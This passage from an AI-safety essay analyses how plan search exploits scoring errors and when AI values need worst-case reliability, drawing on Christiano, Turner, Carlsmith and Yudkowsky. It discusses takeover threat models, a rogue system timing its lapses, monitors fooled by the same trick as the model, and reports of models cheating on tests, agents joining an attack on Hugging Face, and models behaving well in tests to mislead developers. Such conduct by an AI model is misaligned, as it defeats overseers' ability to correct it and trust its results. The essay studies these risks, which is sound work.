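This combines Goodhart's law with an effect that Smith and Winkler (2006) described in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their illustration, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, someone chooses among three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed.

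Comparing more options can still lead to better choices, even if the chosen option turns out worse than it looked. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve, are independent of the options' true worth, and vary as much as the true worth does. Then half of any apparent advantage is real on average, so searching harder still helps. It leads to disaster only if the errors are occasionally far larger than the true differences between options.

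In a hypothetical example, an agent scores almost every plan correctly. The true worth of these plans follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one plan in 100,000 gets a score of 10 when its true worth is −100. The agent draws some plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a flawed plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true worth |
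|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 4.4 | −6 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 7.9 | −62 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | −100 |

Comparing more plans improves the agent's results at first, but then they collapse, even though its scores for individual plans are still right 99.999% of the time. The scores of the plans it chooses keep rising throughout. A developer who tested the agent while it compared 100 plans would see it choose badly about once in 1,000 decisions.

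Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates with Bayesian methods, using prior expectations about the options. An agent that knew good plans rarely score above 5 would be suspicious of a 10. But this works only if the agent has a fair idea of how large its errors can be, and its expectations are unlikely to account for a flaw that nobody has thought of.

### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, agrees that any scoring rule people could write would fail under a search through every possible plan. He thinks it is a mistake to build, or even imagine, an agent that chooses plans this way. In his parable, a mother wants her son to take school seriously. If she makes him care only about how she would rate his behaviour, he will find better ways to get high ratings as he gets smarter, until they have nothing to do with school. If she instead makes him care about working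 hard, he has no reason to look for plans that merely seem like hard work.

Turner treats a value as an influence on decisions in certain situations, as when someone who likes sweets takes one from a bowl, and not as a quantity that a person tries to maximize. A value can therefore be slightly wrong without leading to disaster. For example, a pupil who cares more about grades and one who cares more about learning will probably both do well at school.

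An agent can also choose what to think about. Turner imagines one that values diamonds and foresees that a certain line of thought would trick it into expecting diamonds that never appear. It has a reason to avoid that thinking, because being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds. Turner accepts that such an agent may stumble on a plan it misjudges, but he claims it won't look for one, so how common flawed plans are matters more than whether any exist. In the example above, this would keep the agent near the top of the table.

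Critics answered that considering only a few plans guarantees nothing, because the plans aren't random draws. If training rewarded the agent for suggesting high-scoring plans, much of the search may have happened before the agent started to think. Critics also asked how the mother could be sure of instilling the right value. Her son might come to value difficult work for its own sake, sign up for harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. He would be using all his intelligence to pursue the wrong value, without fooling himself.

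The second objection seems right, and it limits what Turner's reply can show. If he is correct, an agent need not attack its own values, so they don't have to survive the strongest search it could run, but they still have to be close enough to the intended ones. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason not to mistake quartz for diamond, but one that wants clear, shiny stones has no reason to avoid quartz and will fill the world with it.

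### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken values

A planner's search can exploit mistaken beliefs in the same way. An agent that plans by expected value gives each plan the score

$$\text{score}(\text{plan}) = \sum_{o} P(o\mid \text{plan})\cdot u(o),$$

where $P(o\mid\text{plan})$ is how likely the agent thinks the outcome $o$ is if it follows the plan, and $u(o)$ is how much it values that outcome. A plan can get an inflated score because the agent overrates its chance of success or because it overrates the result. The search favours the plan either way. If the flawed plans in the example came from bad predictions instead of bad values, every number in the table would stay the same. A business that picks the most promising of many projects usually suffers from bad predictions, since it knows that it wants profit and misjudges which project will bring it.

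Mistaken beliefs and mistaken values have different effects after the agent acts, which is Yudkowsky's point about reality hitting back. An agent that expected a result worth 10 and gets one it recognizes as worth −100 can revise its beliefs. If its values were at fault, it still rates the result at 10 and sees nothing to correct. This is a reason to expect mistaken beliefs to be corrected sooner than mistaken values.

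The correction can still fail or come too late. An agent learns that a plan was disastrous only after carrying it out, which doesn't help if the damage is irreversible. Some beliefs, such as those about effects decades away, may go untested for as long as the agent relies on them. Learning from one failure may also fix only that failure, as happened with KataGo and its rings of stones. If the agent in the example merely ruled out each plan that failed, its next large search would very likely find another disastrous one.

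Mistaken values can be corrected too, but someone other than the agent has to notice the problem. People who recognize a bad result can object to it and retrain the system, unless the agent stops them.

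## Which standard catastrophic risk calls for

A mistake in a system's values or beliefs does limited damage if people can notice and correct it in time. The case for holding values to a stricter standard than knowledge depends on mistakes that nobody can undo.

### The case for unequal standards

A system trying to cause a catastrophe needs its skills to work only once and can wait for a good opportunity, so a system that people trust not to cause one has to refuse at every opportunity. On this view, it is reasonable to test values by their worst failures and skills by their typical performance, because that matches how the harm would happen.

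Suppose there are $n$ occasions on which a lapse could do irreversible harm. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the system's values fail on occasion $i$, and $s_i$ the chance that it then has the skill to carry the harm through. If the occasions are independent,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i s_i).$$

If a system has 1,000 occasions to cause a catastrophe, a 0.1% chance that its values fail on each, and a 50% chance of succeeding when they do, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39%. To lower that to 1% without making the system less skilled, its values could fail on no more than about one occasion in 50,000. Values that hold 99.9% of the time are therefore far too unreliable to prevent a disaster, even when the system's skills work only half the time.

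The formula treats values and skills alike, since only the product $p_i s_i$ matters. The asymmetry arises because the system can choose when its values lapse. Suppose it would succeed on 100 of the 1,000 occasions, and its values lapse on one occasion in 1,000 on average. If the lapses fall at random, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%. If the system lapses only on the occasions when it would succeed, its chance of lapsing on each of those is 1%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 63%. Its average skill and average rate of lapses are the same in both cases.

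In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini gives the example of GPT-4, which declines when asked how to end all humans but answers countless rewordings of the question. He says such models look aligned under natural use, but people want them to be aligned in the worst case.

Unusual cases also have diagnostic value. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives happen to coincide with helpfulness under normal conditions. Both behave well in typical cases, so they can be distinguished only in edge cases. The same is true of a pupil who understands addition and one who has memorized the usual sums, so this is a reason to test both values and knowledge on unusual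 inputs.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Average behaviour is good enough when no small number of decisions matters much. Paul Christiano calls such a situation low-stakes in *Low stakes alignment*. Developers can then train a system on the decisions that come up, without anticipating every tricky one. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but each bad decision does little harm and retraining corrects the behaviour before anything irreversible happens. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

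Christiano also gives a formal definition. The system makes $T$ decisions. The most that any single decision can change the expected value of the future, if the system behaves well from then on, is $\rho$. The delay before developers can train on the results of a decision is $k$, counted in decisions. The goal is for the system to do nearly as well as a fully aligned one, with a total shortfall of at most

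$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T}\big),$$

where the $O$ means "up to some constant factor". The shortfall per decision is then $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as the decisions mount up. Leaving out the constant, a delay of 100 decisions allows an average loss of 10% of $\rho$ per decision over a million decisions, and 1% over 100 million.

The guarantee is worthless if $\rho k$, the damage the system can do before retraining, is as large as everything at stake. A single decision that could kill everyone makes $\rho$ that large, and good behaviour on all the other decisions can't make up for it. Christiano also admits that mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind only for a well-behaved class of training problems that excludes neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for networks.

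He divides the whole alignment problem roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes". Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. The goal is good average performance when no single action could be catastrophic, and avoiding the worst failures when one could be. For high stakes, they propose searching for inputs that make a model fail and training on them. KataGo's developer tried to repair KataGo the same way, with limited success.

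Christiano's definition is not specific to values. If a system recommends a fatal dose, $\rho$ is the same whether the system miscalculated or meant to kill. His distinction therefore supports a stricter standard for high-stakes decisions, including those that depend on facts, rather than for values as such.

Even where values need the stricter standard, the defence can support only the claim that learned values aren't robust enough, not that they are less robust than learned knowledge.

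### Skills that meet opposition

The defence also leaves out the people who would try to stop a harmful system, some of whom would look for inputs that make it fail. A Go program far better than any human lost this way to an opponent that amateurs could beat. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this program in *The Shallowness of Current AIs* as evidence that current AI is shallow. If this kind of weakness persists in more capable systems, it is also a reason to think that a rogue system might lose.

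The strict scoring rule that testers usually apply to a system's values, under which a single failure means failing the test, also shifts to its skills. Suppose a plan to seize power has 20 steps, and the system has a 90% chance of getting each one past its opponents. If it can't retry a failed step, the whole plan has a 12% chance of working, because its opponents need to block only one step. In AISI's incident, one maintainer's refusal was enough to keep the agent's code out of the project.

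I would not want anyone to lean heavily on this.

Fragile skills help the defenders only if the defenders find the weak point before the plan succeeds, and the attack on KataGo took an enormous number of practice games. Developers could practise against copies of their own model in advance, but the model can also anticipate what the developers will do. In a talk on alignment, Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, contrasts this with COVID, which did not think ahead about vaccines or infiltrate the people developing them.

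Still, a system can choose its moment well only if it can predict when its skills will work. KataGo estimated that it was very likely to win until shortly before it lost, and a rogue agent with a similar blind spot could act at a moment when it was bound to fail. An ordinary test score can underestimate a rogue agent's skills, because the agent chooses when to use them, but it can also overestimate them, because people will be working against the agent.

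*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers what would happen if even superintelligent systems never became robust. It predicts a volatile situation in which the systems might constantly exploit one another, hold back to avoid retaliation, or agree to modify themselves so that they no longer attack. Constant exploitation could harm people even if no single system won.

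### From one lapse to a catastrophe

A jailbreak usually affects only one conversation. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, points out that today's jailbreak inputs don't give the model an option for catastrophic rogue behaviour. A lapse would become that kind of catastrophe only if it lasted, spread to other copies of the model, or happened in a system that already controlled something important. Carlsmith expects that if a few instances of an AI went rogue on strange inputs, people could put the great majority of the others to work on the problem.

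That hope depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about ten copies will fail, and the chance that more than half do is practically zero. If all the copies receive the same input and react the same way, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. The average failure rate is 1% in both cases, so a tester who reports only the average can't distinguish a manageable number of failures from a small chance that every copy fails at once.

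Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same issue about safety techniques. Every technique fails under some conditions, and using several protects people only to the extent that the techniques don't all fail under the same conditions. If a monitor is built from the model it monitors, for example, the same trick may well work on both.

Events in 2026 give some reason to worry about shared failures. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents in AISI's test built on what an earlier agent had left behind. The well-behaved instances did not contain the others in either case.

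Misuse is different because it can cause harm after the conversation ends. Someone who gets working instructions for making a pathogen still has them after closing the chat. A brief lapse by the model can therefore contribute to a catastrophe, though the instructions have to be correct and a person still has to carry them out.

### Small errors that add up

Some harms don't require a dramatic lapse. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people there didn't understand what AI was doing, it could still do great damage through a thousand small steps that nobody could judge.

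A worst-case test is of little use for measuring the harm a system does over a million ordinary decisions, because a determined search will find some input on which almost any system gives terrible advice. The average is the right measure, provided it accounts for the direction of the errors. Suppose a system advises on 10,000 budgets and gets each one wrong by $1,000. If the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about $100,000. If they all go the same way, the total is off by $10 million. A test that counts wrong answers would give the same score in both cases. The consistent error could come from a value, such as a slight preference for the developer's products, or from a belief, such as an outdated idea of what concrete costs.

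Retraining corrects such errors only if the people in charge can recognize them. Carlsmith describes how it can make them worse when a model tampers with the tests for its own code and the reward doesn't reflect the cheating, because training then reinforces it. Leading models still cheated often in AISI's tests, so it seems premature to say, as one reader of Christiano's post later did, that existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem.

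### False beliefs and good intentions

A system with good values can also cause a catastrophe if it has false beliefs. For example, a system that runs a laboratory may release a virus strain because it wrongly believes the strain is harmless. Anthropic's four hacking incidents were similar but less serious. Claude attacked real networks that the testers had told it were simulated.

An AI's values can also depend on its beliefs. Carlsmith imagines an AI that behaves well because it has something like a religion and expects punishment for misbehaving. When it learns that no punishment is coming, it loses that reason to behave well. Its values fail because its knowledge improved, so a test of only its knowledge or only its values would miss the danger.

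The defence of unequal standards is still partly right. A system that is merely mistaken has no reason to hide its plans, wait until nobody is watching or resist correction. Its failures fall more or less at random, as in the example with a 10% chance of catastrophe, whereas a hostile system can aim for the 63%. But an attacker who controls what a well-meaning system believes can choose when it fails. The facts behind an irreversible decision therefore need testing under attack as much as the values do, even if the rest of the system's knowledge does not.

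### The inputs that matter

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, proposes that an AI's motivations must produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. This requirement is stricter than good average behaviour but much weaker than good behaviour on every possible input. A dangerous input is a whole situation in which the AI has an option that would give it a real chance of disempowering humanity. Even there, the AI may ignore its instructions and do something odd, as long as it does nothing catastrophic.

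He argues that an AI's motivations have to be exactly right only if people let it reshape the future without further correction. He thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and reject options for going rogue, which he thinks leaves more room for error. Image classifiers misclassify altered pictures that would fool no human, yet they recognize cats in new photographs reliably enough to be useful. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in some odd cases, and still tell the truth whenever it matters.

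Carlsmith's reason is that rejecting bad options is more like sorting photographs into cats and non-cats than like producing the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat is good enough for sorting, but a search for the most catlike image will find images that score highly because of the concept's errors. He concedes that an AI that might destroy the world should meet a far higher standard of reliability than an image classifier.

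His requirement limits which occasions count toward $n$ in the formula for catastrophe. Developers can lower the risk by making an AI's values more reliable and by reducing $n$, for instance by restricting what the AI can reach. Similarly, an employer relies on audits and the law, as well as honesty, to stop an accountant from embezzling. But the inputs an AI receives also depend on who can send them. If strangers can write to a system with dangerous powers, any jailbreak they can find could be among the inputs that matter.

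Yudkowsky and Soares think this set of inputs will also grow stranger. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, they argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike those in its training because it would have so many more options. They compare this with modern food, nearly all of which would have been extreme by our ancestors' standards. Carlsmith calls their scenario plausible but not inevitable. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, test it at its new level, and keep training it on the kind of work it will do. If they checked a small random share of that work and the AI couldn't tell which share, the dangerous occasions would look just like the ones in training.

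This seems a good answer for systems somewhat more capable than today's. It gets weaker as capability grows because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, an AI good enough at manipulation or hacking has dangerous options in almost any setting, so fewer inputs are safe to test.

### Why nobody can rehearse a dangerous input

Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". The only way developers can check whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take over is to give it one, and if it accepts, they can't retrain it and try again. One refusal isn't enough, because later systems will get chances of their own.

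People sometimes get such things right the first time. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him if he handed Bob a gun, although Bob has never had the chance. The first human moon landing succeeded after engineers had tested its parts in other ways. AI is harder because developers may be unable to judge its work even on safe inputs and don't understand its internal processing well. Unlike a rocket, an AI system may also behave well during tests in order to mislead its developers.

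An AI could also fail without any deception. It might never steal because it objects to breaking locks, but have no objection to bypassing electronic ones. Or it might be like an honest candidate who becomes corrupt once in office. Carlsmith thinks preventing deliberate deception is probably the hardest part of the problem, but he says he is least sure how to rule out these other failures.

Simulations help, but they test the right thing only if the AI believes that the opportunity to misbehave is real. An AI that recognizes the test may refuse for show, or misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake. A thousand refusals in simulation therefore don't establish a failure rate for the real situation, because the AI may not treat the two alike. Carlsmith suggests studying how AIs handle comparable changes of situation among safe inputs, and combining this with tools for reading their internal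 processing. This evidence would be less direct than what a tester can get for arithmetic, where a wrong answer in the test does no harm.

### Human values under pressure

Nobody has shown that human values would pass these tests. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI safety discussions, argues that machine learning systems tend to misbehave on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no obvious reason to think people are different. He suspects the problem goes beyond rare lapses, and that human values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and give more or less arbitrary results outside it.

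A well-meaning AI could push people out of that region by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or by producing extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. Someone else's AI could push them out deliberately. Dai thinks the attacker has the advantage, because it is easy to measure whether a target has adopted a view but hard to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

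One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions are unreliable, and that such reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that people's intuitions and reasoning can check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and he doubted that the check would work against optimization much stronger than that of cults and propagandists.

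Another participant asked what it could mean for human values to fail, since there is no outside standard to compare them with. A language model's values can be compared with the ones its developers trained it to have. The nearest equivalent for a person may be what they would endorse after calm reflection, but a good enough manipulator could change that too.

If Dai is right, either people have no values or having values doesn't require immunity to every possible input. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, so testing reviewers only on typical proposals isn't enough.

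An AI with merely human robustness might still be unsafe. Someone who tries to corrupt an official gets a few attempts, and the official remembers and can report them. The same person can try a request on a model thousands of times, with the model starting afresh each time, and then use whatever works on every copy. Carlsmith also separates whether AIs are less trustworthy than people from whether anyone should have the option to take over the world, and he wouldn't give people that option either. Dai's argument also doesn't show that human values are less robust than human knowledge, because manipulators often change what people want by changing what they believe.

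### Four routes to catastrophe

The right statistic depends on how the harm would happen. Even when nobody is searching for failures, an average can hide the failures that matter. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that training for average performance can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events more or less uncontrolled. An assistant might be safe in nearly all its conversations and still suggest one action that causes harm on a huge scale.

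| Route | What to measure about values | What to measure about knowledge | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse by outsiders** | How much time, money and skill the best available attack needs to get seriously dangerous help | How accurate and usable that help is after the attack | The attacker chooses the input, can try repeatedly, and may need to succeed only once |
| **Accident at scale** | The rate of severely harmful choices per use, including very rare ones, multiplied by the number of uses | The rate of factual errors that would cause severe harm, multiplied in the same way | Nobody selects the inputs, so frequency and severity determine the risk |
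| **An agent acting on its own aims** | The chance of at least one lapse over all the dangerous occasions it will meet, and whether copies lapse together | The chance that its plan works against active opposition, at a moment it chooses | The agent picks its moment, but its plan has to survive people who are trying to stop it |
| **Slow accumulation of errors** | The average size and direction of its bias over ordinary decisions | The average size and direction of its factual errors, and how soon people notice them | No single decision matters much, but errors in the same direction add up |
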